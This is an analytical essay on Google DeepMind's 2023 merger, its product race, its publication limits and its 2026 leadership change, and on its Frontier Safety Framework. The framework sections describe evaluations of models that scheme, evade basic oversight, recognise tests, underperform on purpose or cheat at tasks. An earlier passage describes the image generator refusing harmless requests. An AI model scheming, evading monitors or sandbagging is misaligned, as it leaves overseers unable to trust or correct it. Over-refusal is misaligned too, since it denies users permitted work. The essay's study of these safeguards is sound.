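Hassabis said researchers had felt for two or three years that AI systems were becoming mature enough to leave the lab, and that the public's enthusiasm for ChatGPT confirmed it. In his account, AI was entering an engineering phase that needed far more computing power, and even Google could not back every project. He said the leaders of the research groups discussed this with Pichai and concluded that they should concentrate their efforts. He denied that Pichai had simply told him about the merger.

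Hassabis's account differs less from Patel's than it sounds. Google learned from ChatGPT what the public wanted, but ChatGPT also gave the public an alternative to Google. Hassabis talked about what Google learned and left out the competition. He was more open about competition later in the interview, when he called himself "an incredibly competitive person" and said that researchers want to be first.

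He was less consistent about the two labs' cultures. Early in the interview he said they had been "quite different". When Patel asked about reports of a clash, he said the cultures were much more alike than outsiders thought, and that the merger had been "surprisingly smooth and pleasant". While planning the merger, the leaders had listed each lab's ten biggest breakthroughs, and he estimated that together these made up 80–90% of those behind modern AI.

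Hassabis also argued that products would help the research, because an assistant that is useful every day needs planning, memory and reasoning, as AGI does. He was already arguing for learning from millions of users, as he later did to Abram. If he is right, the lab could serve Google's customers and still pursue its original mission. But his argument shows only that products help a lab reach AGI, not that they help it understand each step.

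By 2026 Hassabis was putting more weight on computing power as a reason for the merger. In *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two "frontier projects under one umbrella". In the same interview he said he was proud of having revived a "shipping culture" at Google, with fast releases and calculated risks, while staying scientific and rigorous about what it released.

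### Careful work, or an answer to OpenAI?

Hassabis's point about computing power is sound. Two labs that each train a frontier model duplicate much of the work, and each ends up with a weaker model than they could have built together. The importance of his point depends on how much weaker those separate models are.

The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, which means it doubled about every six months. If Google had split its computers equally between two projects, each would have been about six months behind a rival of Google's size. This is a rough figure, since a lab can also gain from better methods. The merger addressed a real shortage of computing power, but the shortage was urgent only because a rival was ahead and six months can decide who leads a race. A six-month delay would hardly have mattered in the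 programme that Hassabis described to Abram, which would have taken a decade or two longer.

A better argument that the merger served caution is that it could end a race within Google. Two rival labs in one company have reasons to hurry, hide results from each other and compete for computers. With Hassabis responsible for both, Google could apply one set of safety tests, and the combined lab would be led by someone who had worried about AGI for longer than almost anyone in the industry. The merger also created a small version of the single team he had long wanted.

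A single team removes the pressure only if it has no strong outside rivals, and Google merged its labs because it faced such rivals.

The timing also suggests that competition, more than the need for computing power, prompted the merger. That need had been growing since at least 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 showed what a very large language model could do, but Google had kept the labs separate. It merged them 141 days after ChatGPT came out and ten weeks after Bard's mistake. On the day of the merger, Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, called it Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

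About five months after ChatGPT's release, within weeks of the merger, Hassabis told Mallaby in private, "This is wartime". He said OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". Around the same time, he was publicly calling for AGI to be developed through careful, controlled experiments.

Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, on the condition that Hassabis could veto direct quotations. That condition is a reason to read the book's flattering passages with some care, but it also makes the wartime remark more convincing, because Hassabis could have vetoed it.

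Hassabis may not have wanted the merger much. According to The Decoder, insiders told The Information that he had considered leaving Google before it happened, and that he was "deeply frustrated" afterwards by the company's focus on commercial AI. They also said he had reorganised parts of the lab to give pure research more weight again. These anonymous accounts are hard to reconcile with the excitement about products that he expressed to Patel, but they are consistent with his later remark that he would have left AI in the lab for longer.

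On balance, competition best explains why Google merged the labs when it did and why it wanted them to move faster. The shortage of computing power explains why it chose to have one lab instead of two. Hassabis may well have hoped to use his new position to make the work more careful, but neither he nor Pichai structured the merger to do that.

A year later Pichai listed the merger among the changes that had improved Google's "velocity and execution", and credited it with speeding up Gemini (Google). In April 2026 Hassabis told the 20VC podcast that the lab had picked up its pace by going back to a "startup or entrepreneurial" way of working, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026).

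## What has the product race changed in the lab's work?

Before the merger, DeepMind published a paper about its chatbot Sparrow but did not release the chatbot. Google DeepMind released its first Gemini model on 6 December 2023, less than eight months after the merger. Google put Gemini into Bard the same day and renamed Bard Gemini two months later.

### The release record

| Model | First available outside Google | Days since the previous model in the table |
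|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 104 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |

Google often called these first versions "experimental" or a "preview", and some went only to developers at first. The average gap is about 161 days. The table leaves out many smaller models. It also leaves out Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google promised for June 2026 but had not released by mid-August, and Gemini 4, which Google had begun to train by then.

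Despite the product race, the gaps between Gemini releases have not steadily shortened. Google has released a new generation about once a year: Gemini 2.0 came 371 days after the first model, and Gemini 3 came 342 days after that. Google followed these generations with improved versions within two to four months.

The product race leaves little time to study a model before building a better one. On 8 February 2024 Google released Ultra, the largest version of Gemini 1.0. A week later it announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it said was about as good and needed less computing power. Google's researchers had worked with Ultra for longer, but they can't have learned much from a week of public use. Hassabis now says that developers need millions of users to understand their systems fully, but the lab had built Ultra's successor before most of those users arrived.

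### Product teams join the lab

Google DeepMind also took over some of Google's products. In April 2024 Pichai moved the model-building teams from Google Research into the lab, along with the responsible AI teams. On 17 October 2024 he added the team that made the Gemini app. The teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini API, which programmers use to build on the models, followed in January 2025.

Before the merger, Alphabet did not require DeepMind to build a business of its own. Eighteen months after the merger, the lab was running a consumer app that competed directly with ChatGPT.

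Pichai said that moving the app team would help researchers learn from users and get new models into the app faster. Hassabis's argument supports the first aim, since a researcher who sees real failures has more evidence than one who sees only test scores. The second aim works against it, because a team that has to release its next model quickly has less time to find out why the last one failed.

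### The image generator

An embarrassing failure may have contributed to the move. On 1 February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot, using Google DeepMind's Imagen 2 model. The app then belonged to a different part of Google, under Prabhakar Raghavan, who also ran search and advertising.

Within three weeks, users were sharing historical pictures that were obviously wrong. When they asked for America's founding fathers, the app drew Black and Native American men in eighteenth-century clothes. It drew women as popes, and when someone asked for a German soldier in 1943, it put Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Some users also found that it refused to draw white people. On 22 February Google stopped the app from making pictures of people.

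Raghavan explained the next day that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because image models tend to draw the same kind of person whenever someone asks for a doctor or a footballer. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

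A tester with a list of fifty historical figures and groups would have found the first error in an afternoon. Google's engineers had corrected a known fault without testing what else the correction would do, which Hassabis's method is supposed to prevent.

Few people suffered lasting harm, and Google could turn the feature off at once, which fits the case for releasing early and fixing mistakes later. The repair fits that case less well. Hassabis said at a conference in Barcelona on 26 February that he hoped the feature would be back within a few weeks. Google began to restore it on 28 August, 188 days after suspending it, and at first only for paying users who wrote in English. The new version used a different model, Imagen 3, and would not make realistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. Google could not go back to an earlier version because it had none that drew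 people well.

Pichai told employees that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more testing by people who try to make a product misbehave. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, writes that Hassabis demanded more control after the failure and won it. The app team joined his lab eight months later. If Constantin is right, Hassabis himself sought more authority over products, and he could reasonably have thought that a scientist in charge would have noticed the error.

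### Fewer papers, later

Google began publishing less before the merger. According to the *Washington Post*, Jeff Dean told his researchers in February 2023 that Google would now share their work only after turning it into products. Google had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI had built ChatGPT on it.

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. Researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and wait six months before publishing "strategic" work on generative AI. One former researcher said it was almost impossible to publish on the subject. A current researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

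One employee told the newspaper that the lab had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said the lab had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared OpenAI would see it as retaliation. A person close to the lab replied that it did not block papers on security weaknesses, and that it gave the affected companies time to fix them before publication. Google DeepMind said that it had always been committed to advancing AI research, and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

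That answer does not contradict the main account, because a lab can preserve its researchers' ability to publish and still make them wait six months. The story about the blocked Gemini paper is weaker evidence because it comes from one unnamed person, but it is also the most serious. Withholding a method doesn't make a lab's evaluations of its own systems less credible, but if the lab also withholds unfavourable comparisons, outsiders can't trust the favourable ones.

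Hassabis had already suggested that AI labs might have to publish less for safety reasons, and the rules that the *Financial Times* described could also serve that purpose. DeepMind published the Chinchilla research in 2022 after its ethics board had debated the risks. That research would almost certainly count as strategic today, so competition may have done more than ethical debate to limit what DeepMind publishes.

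But a fixed delay of six months makes more sense as a commercial rule than as a safety rule. Six months is slightly longer than the average gap between the main Gemini releases, so by the time a paper appears, Google has usually had a chance to use the idea in a product. Safety does not require delaying a harmless but profitable finding, and a dangerous one may still be dangerous after six months.

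### AlphaFold 3 without its code

The best-documented dispute about openness was over DeepMind's biology model AlphaFold 3. The lab had released AlphaFold 2's code with its paper, but it withheld AlphaFold 3's code when that paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024.

AlphaFold 3 predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, a class that includes most medicines. This ability was much more valuable to drug companies than predicting the shapes of proteins, which the new model also did and which had been its predecessor's main use. Google DeepMind said AlphaFold 3 was at least 50% more accurate than existing methods at predicting how proteins interact with other kinds of molecule.

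Scientists could use the model for non-commercial work through a free website, the AlphaFold Server. At first each person could run ten predictions a day, and the server accepted only a limited list of small molecules, so a chemist couldn't use it to check how a newly designed compound might bind to a protein. The paper included pseudocode, which describes the program step by step but can't run on a computer.

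Researchers protested within days. More than 1,000 people signed an open letter to *Nature* arguing that other scientists could not test or build on the paper's claims without the code. The journal's policy normally requires authors to make code available. One of the letter's organisers, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had asked for the code but not received it. In an editorial, *Nature* defended its decision to publish without the code, pointing out that companies fund much of the world's research and that a journal which insisted on full openness would see less of that research.

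On 13 May 2024, five days after the AlphaFold 3 paper came out, Google DeepMind's head of science, Pushmeet Kohli, promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The code came out on 11 November, 187 days after the paper. Academics could apply for the weights, but companies could not use them. By then several groups, including the start-up Chai Discovery and the Chinese company Baidu, had built similar models from the published description. Their work showed that the paper gave enough detail to work from, but they had spent months rebuilding something that already existed.

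Kohli had told *Nature* that the lab needed to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic Labs' ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. Isomorphic had helped develop AlphaFold 3 and was using it to design drugs. So the chatbot race does not explain this decision, at least not directly, but commercial interests had influenced even the work that Hassabis held up as the alternative to the race.

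That complicates the ideal path Hassabis described to Abram in 2026, with many AlphaFolds and many companies like Isomorphic. Each company would have a reason to keep its best tool to itself. Scientists would gain the medicines but might lose some of the openness that made AlphaFold 2 so easy for outsiders to check.

### The science that continued

Google DeepMind kept doing science. In December 2024 it published GenCast, a weather model that forecasts up to 15 days ahead, and released the code and weights. GenCast was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

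AlphaGenome followed in June 2025. It takes a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts how cells will use it, such as which genes they will switch on and how strongly. Only about 2% of the human genome codes for proteins, and biologists understand much of the rest poorly. With AlphaGenome, they can change one letter and see how the prediction changes. It matched or beat the best other models in 24 of 26 tests of predicting how such changes affect gene regulation. Researchers could use it at once through an online service for non-commercial work, and this time the lab released the code and weights together with the journal paper, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

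The lab also used Gemini for research. AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to write programs, scores the programs automatically, and has the models improve the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, from 1969. It also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing power. AlphaEvolve is good evidence for Hassabis's claim that products and research can help each other, because its researchers used models Google had built to sell.

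Isomorphic Labs has raised plenty of money but has yet to test a drug in people. In January 2024 it signed agreements with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5 million upfront and almost $3 billion if every project succeeded. A year later, Hassabis said at Davos that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025. That date has slipped by at least a year. The delay doesn't show that Gemini took resources from Isomorphic, because drug discovery is slow everywhere and Isomorphic has its own staff and investors.

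Some evidence suggests that projects inside the lab compete for resources. Former employees told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that projects to improve Gemini increasingly got priority for data and computing power. Cai (2026) reported for Reuters in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that the lab and Google's cloud division had also clashed over the company's limited supply of AI chips. Google has not published how it divides its computers between Gemini and science, so outsiders cannot measure the change.

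Work on scientific models may have survived the competition partly because training them takes little computing power. Google DeepMind said that it trained a single AlphaGenome model in four hours, with half the computing power it had used for Enformer, a similar model from 2021. The lab could train many such models with a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier model needs. But the people who know how to design these models are harder to replace, and the lab was losing some of them by the summer of 2026.

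### The summer of 2026

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 outperformed every rival when it came out in November 2025, and that OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI soon released stronger models.

In April 2026, after Anthropic had shown a preview of its model Claude Mythos, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin spoke to hundreds of employees and urged the lab to move faster, Cai reported. Although Brin no longer had an executive title, he had been using his influence to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human help. A year earlier, Hassabis had told Perrigo that people would need safeguards that a self-improving system could not move. There is no sign in Cai's account that Brin made this work wait for such safeguards.

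At its developer conference in May, Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro and said it would release the model in June. The company missed that date, then another in mid-July, and Nolan counted three missed deadlines in all. It did release three smaller Flash models. Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, told Nolan that the best of these was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

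Two of the lab's best-known researchers left in a single week in June. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, went to Anthropic too.

Employees told Nolan that people left for large offers of money from rivals, out of frustration at being behind, or to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Brin had recommended those hours in a February 2025 memo to Gemini staff, calling them the "sweet spot" of productivity and writing that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot".

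Alex Turner, who had worked on the lab's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June over a deal with the Pentagon. Google had agreed in April to let the Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Turner said he had spent months arguing against the deal inside the company without success. In May, a group of London staff began trying to form a union.

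On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of the lab. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained chief executive of Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. In a post quoted in ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), Pichai made him responsible for "all aspects of model development", the lab's research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve developers.

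Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced on the same day that he was leaving after 27 years at the company. He was starting Discovery Loop, a company to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's leaders. Alphabet was one of its first investors. Nolan reports that Dean told the *New York Times* his team would be free, outside a public company, to make choices that were not purely in the company's financial interest. His remark suggests that researchers at Google had less of that freedom.

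Constantin noted that Kavukcuoglu was now the only Gemini co-lead still at Google. Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% that day. The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that their daily work would stay the same, but that several non-technical teams would move from the lab into Google's corporate structure, two people told Cai.

Google denied that it had trouble keeping staff, and said that fewer of its AI employees had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Even if that is true, the company could still have lost the people who led its most important work.

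### Was Gemini 3.5 Pro late because Google was careful?

A cautious lab and a struggling lab can look the same from the outside, because both miss release dates. If Google had held Gemini 3.5 Pro back because of a worrying safety test result, the delay would be the best example so far of Hassabis's method in practice.

The evidence suggests that Google has struggled to keep up with its rivals in coding and agents. Two people told Cai that Google had delayed the model by two months after internal tests showed it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding. Three engineers independently gave Nolan a similar explanation. One of them traced the problem to the summer of 2025, when Google was protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT as a chatbot, while its rivals worked on programming and on agents that carry out long tasks. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed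 to improve in both areas. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) put the lab roughly six months behind the frontier in coding.

If the engineer is right, the product race helped cause the delay, because Google concentrated on one competitor's product and missed where the market was going next. Hassabis's preference for long-term science may also have played a part. Cai recalls an earlier Reuters investigation that found Hassabis had resisted some projects that might have earned money or strengthened Google's position. His allies at Google rejected the suggestion that he had neglected the business. Even if the investigation was right, resisting those projects would be a disagreement over priorities, not a decision to stop a model because of a bad safety result.

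There is a little evidence that safety contributed to the delay. The spokesperson told Nolan that Gemini 3.5 Pro was "in testing", which could include safety tests. Companies also keep some worrying results private, and the employees who spoke to reporters may not have known about them. But Google had a strong reason to mention safety if it could, because investors and customers would probably have thought better of a company that was holding back a dangerous model than of one whose model couldn't program well enough. Google does not seem to have offered that explanation, and nobody quoted in the reports did either.

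Google showed some discipline by not releasing a model that fell short. But competitors set the standard, and it would rise each time they released something better. Google seems to have asked whether the model was good enough to compete, rather than whether it was good enough for its purpose, as a scientist who fixes a pass mark in advance would.

During the delay, while Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing, Google said it had begun to train Gemini 4. Hassabis praised the new model's progress in the note announcing his change of job. A lab that must understand each system before building a stronger one would have waited, but waiting would have put Google further behind.

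### Free to do science, or out of the room?

Hassabis wrote on social media that the change in his role would let him focus on long-term strategy and on speeding up scientific discoveries, including cures for disease, according to AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). He told staff in a note that AGI felt "close at hand" and that it was critical to get the next steps right.

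Good evidence supports this account. Two people who knew his thinking told Albergotti that he had been moving away from the job for at least a year, that nobody had pushed him out, and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. Albergotti had interviewed him in June and found him uninterested in talking about Google's products, even the successful ones. Google also said that Hassabis had long been considering the move and that it had nothing to do with Gemini's results. This fits what he had been saying publicly since 2025, when he told *The Guardian* that he would have left AI in the lab for longer.

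The timing makes Google's denial harder to accept in full, because the company announced the change during a long delay to its most important model and two months after losing Shazeer and Jumper. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to a failing project with a large reorganisation. An executive told Albergotti that people at Google expected the change to speed up AI development. Even if Hassabis wanted to go, Google may also have welcomed the change.

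Hassabis no longer decides what the lab releases, so he can object to a model he thinks is unsafe but can't stop its release. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at Google DeepMind, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. In his note, Hassabis said he would work with Pichai on strategy and global AGI matters and "advise" Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, as quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

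It is less clear how much Hassabis had been deciding before the announcement. As late as February 2026, Fortune (2026) described him as running all of Google's AI work, including Gemini. Yet five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had overseen development of the models for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had begun to hand Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023. The Information concluded that the announcement meant little, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Hassabis himself wrote in his note that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu, "as they have been for a while".

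So the change probably made little difference to the lab's daily work, but it matters more for the rare decision that Hassabis's argument is about. A chief executive who has delegated almost everything can still block a model's release when a test goes badly. Hassabis had that power on 4 August, whether or not he ever used it. Two days later, the final say belonged to an executive whose job is to make Gemini competitive and whose superior, Pichai, answers to Alphabet's shareholders.

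Kavukcuoglu may be just as careful as Hassabis. He is also a scientist, he helped create DQN, and a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep its research autonomy under him. But nobody can hold him to Hassabis's argument that understanding should come before the next step, because he has not made it publicly.

In 2022, Hassabis imagined the period just before AGI as the time to stop improving the systems and study them. He later gave up the authority to stop work on Google's systems, in the same note in which he told his staff that this period was near. He could reasonably answer that a veto over one company's models was never worth much. If Google had stopped while OpenAI and Anthropic went on, AGI would have arrived anyway, and he may do more good by spending his time on governments and other labs than on Gemini's release dates.

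## Are Gemini models tested like experiments before release?

Google DeepMind has written rules, called the Frontier Safety Framework, for testing its most capable models and deciding whether to release them. It has revised these rules three times since 2024. Koray Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on the lab's major decisions, but with the framework he doesn't have to judge each Gemini model from scratch.

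### Five critical levels

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), on 17 April 2026. The framework covers only the gravest risks, and other company policies cover the rest. For each risk, the lab works out how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A model with those abilities has reached a "critical capability level".

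| Area | A model reaches the critical level if it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do when the stakes are high, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | 2+ |
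| Speeding up AI research | has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automating AI research | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The last column shows how well the lab thinks developers should protect such a model's weights from theft, on a scale based on one from the research organisation RAND. In the first three areas, the lab compares the harm with what people could do without generative AI.

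Version 3.1 also introduced two lower "tracked" levels. One is for models that could help with a weapons attack that would cause significant but not severe harm. The other is for models that might act against their developers. A model reaches this second level when it has enough situational awareness, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that the lab "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

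A model reaches the level for speeding up AI research only after AI progress has sped up. To judge this, the lab may use records of its own progress as well as tests. It reasonably argues that no outsider is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research with a Google model. But by the time the records show a clear change, the faster research may already have produced the next model.

### From the first test to the release

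A new frontier model goes through these steps:

1. Before the first release outside the company, testers run "early warning evaluations" for each risk. They give the model tools and extra computing time, because users will probably do the same.
2. The lab compares the results with an "alert threshold". It sets this threshold low enough to get a warning before a model reaches the critical level.
3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, staff study how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if they need them, and draw up a response plan.
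4. If the model has reached a critical level, the lab adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and watching for misuse. Staff test the safeguards and write a "safety case". Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe this as a convincing argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is within an acceptable bound.
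5. An "appropriate governance function" inside Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The lab releases the model only if the answer is yes.
6. After release, the lab watches for incidents and revises its assessment if necessary.

A later version of a model needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the lab believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The lab can also skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a small group of trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk.

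This is recognisably an experiment, because the lab has a theory of how harm could happen, a test of that theory and a result that should trigger action. But the Framework gives Google a lot of freedom where a strict experiment would give it none.

After a model reaches the alert threshold, the lab's response plan may include a new threshold if staff decide that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This will sometimes be justified, since a test can turn out to be easier than its designers thought. But outsiders can't tell whether it was justified unless the lab publishes the old threshold, the new one and its reasons for the change.

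Google may also take its competitors into account. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding Gemini won't stop a criminal who can get the same help elsewhere, but it works badly as a rule for a whole industry. Suppose three companies each have a model that could help with a serious cyberattack. Once the least careful company releases its model, the other two can argue that the help is already available, and all three models end up in public use.

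A dangerous result doesn't have to stop the lab from building a stronger model. The Framework requires safeguards against misuse before a model is released outside Google, but it explicitly exempts further development. For models that can speed up AI research, the lab must also have safeguards in place before risky uses inside the company, but not before further development. The only condition on development is that the weights are secure enough, and Google can decide that its existing security is sufficient. The Framework has no equivalent of Hassabis's first requirement, which was to understand a system before building a stronger one.

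The newsletter writer frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement overall but called its new governance section thin. That section is one paragraph about well-defined responsibilities and "escalation procedures". It does not name the people or committees who decide on a release, so an outsider can't tell whether they would lose anything by blocking it. Google DeepMind does acknowledge that its assessments will often be partly subjective and that it is "balancing safety with innovation".

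### What has changed since 2024

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version of the framework on 17 May, four days before governments and AI companies met in Seoul to discuss AI safety. That version covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research and autonomy, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The lab used "autonomy" to mean a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself.

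Later versions of the framework widened its coverage. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would aim to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious risk to the public that the lab had not dealt with. That September, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented version 3.0, which added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Autonomy no longer has its own critical level, though the tracked level for stealth covers some of the same concern.

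The lab also dropped two of its firmer promises. In 2024 it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (which counts better methods as well as more chips) and after every three months of further training. Version 3.1 instead ties the full assessment to a model's release. The first version also said that if a model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready, the lab would put deployment or development on hold, or take extra precautions to keep the model from reaching the critical level unprotected. This came fairly close to the pause Hassabis had imagined in 2022. The current rules still let Google block a release, but they allow further development once the weights are secure.

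### Gemini 3 Pro and its successor

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two sets of hacking exercises. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard exercises in the older set but none of the 13 in a newer, more realistic set. The lab concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and released it.

Making a harder test when a model has nearly mastered the old one is good practice, but 13 exercises is a small sample. A model that could complete one in five such exercises would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 13 if it had one try at each. The result is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not do such work reliably, but weaker evidence that it could not do it at all.

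Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, also reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Its results in AI research are harder to interpret. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average score of 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. A score of 1 matches a human expert's reference solution. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the time a program took to adjust a language model from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the expert's solution.

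Google said that 1.27 was still below the alert threshold for AI research. That may be right, because RE-Bench tasks are short and have a preset measure of success, while researchers spend much of their time working out which problems are worth solving. But the Framework does not give the threshold as a number, so readers can't tell how close 1.27 was to it.

The model also improved at working out its own situation. It succeeded almost every time in three tests that no earlier model had solved consistently, including one on how often its overseers check its work. It was inconsistent in the other tests, so Google judged that it had not reached the alert threshold for this ability either.

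One of Google DeepMind's main arguments about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, depends on what its models can't do. In 2025 the lab's researchers published 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They argued that a model that fails them is very unlikely to be able to cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals are. This approach is sensible because it doesn't require the lab to judge a model's intentions. Barrett and his co-authors reviewed the safety case from outside the lab, which is the sort of scrutiny Hassabis's method needs. But the argument no longer holds once a model starts to pass the tests. The lab would then have to show that the model isn't inclined to scheme, or that the lab's safeguards would catch it if it did. Both are harder to establish, especially if the model can recognise a test.

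### Gemini 4 Argon

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and opened it to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). On the same day, it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a post by two of its safety and security leaders (Dragan and Popa, 2026). This was a staged release of the kind Hassabis recommends, though the first stage lasted only 13 days.

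Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. Google assessed Argon against its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and against both tracked levels. For weapons, the company also considered whether the model knew it was being tested and might have done badly on purpose. A separate assessment covered whether Argon cheats at tasks or oversteps its instructions.

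Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but it did find that Argon was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. The wording suggests that Google looked at its whole research process as well as the model's test scores. Together these are a better guide to the critical level than RE-Bench alone. Only Google can see how fast its own research is going, so an outsider would need the company's records to check this finding.

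Outside testers examined Argon for all three kinds of misuse, but Google wrote the account of their work as well as its own. It described the outside tests in about a page for each kind of misuse, compared with about 11 pages for its own tests of manipulation. A short section can still contain an important result, and some findings about weapons are too dangerous to publish.

### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

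Google hadn't always published this much, or this quickly. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within a week it was offering the model free to all Gemini app users.

Two weeks after the release, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said Google had broken earlier promises. In July 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models, including safety test results. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, they had agreed to be open about how they assess risks and whether outsiders, such as government institutes, take part.

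Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. TechCrunch pointed out that Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash either, though that model was already generally available. Calling 2.5 Pro "experimental" also did not reduce the number of people using it. Scientists who call something an experiment usually take on more duties to the people involved, but Google used the label to postpone its duty to publish the documents.

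The first card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, called it meager. Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that the company might then release specialised versions, such as one for cybersecurity, without separate results, even though further training can make a model behave very differently from the original.

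Google repeated its plan in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which it updated on 9 May. It published the full technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), on 17 June, when the model became generally available. Google had kept to its timetable, but the public had already been using the model for 12 weeks.

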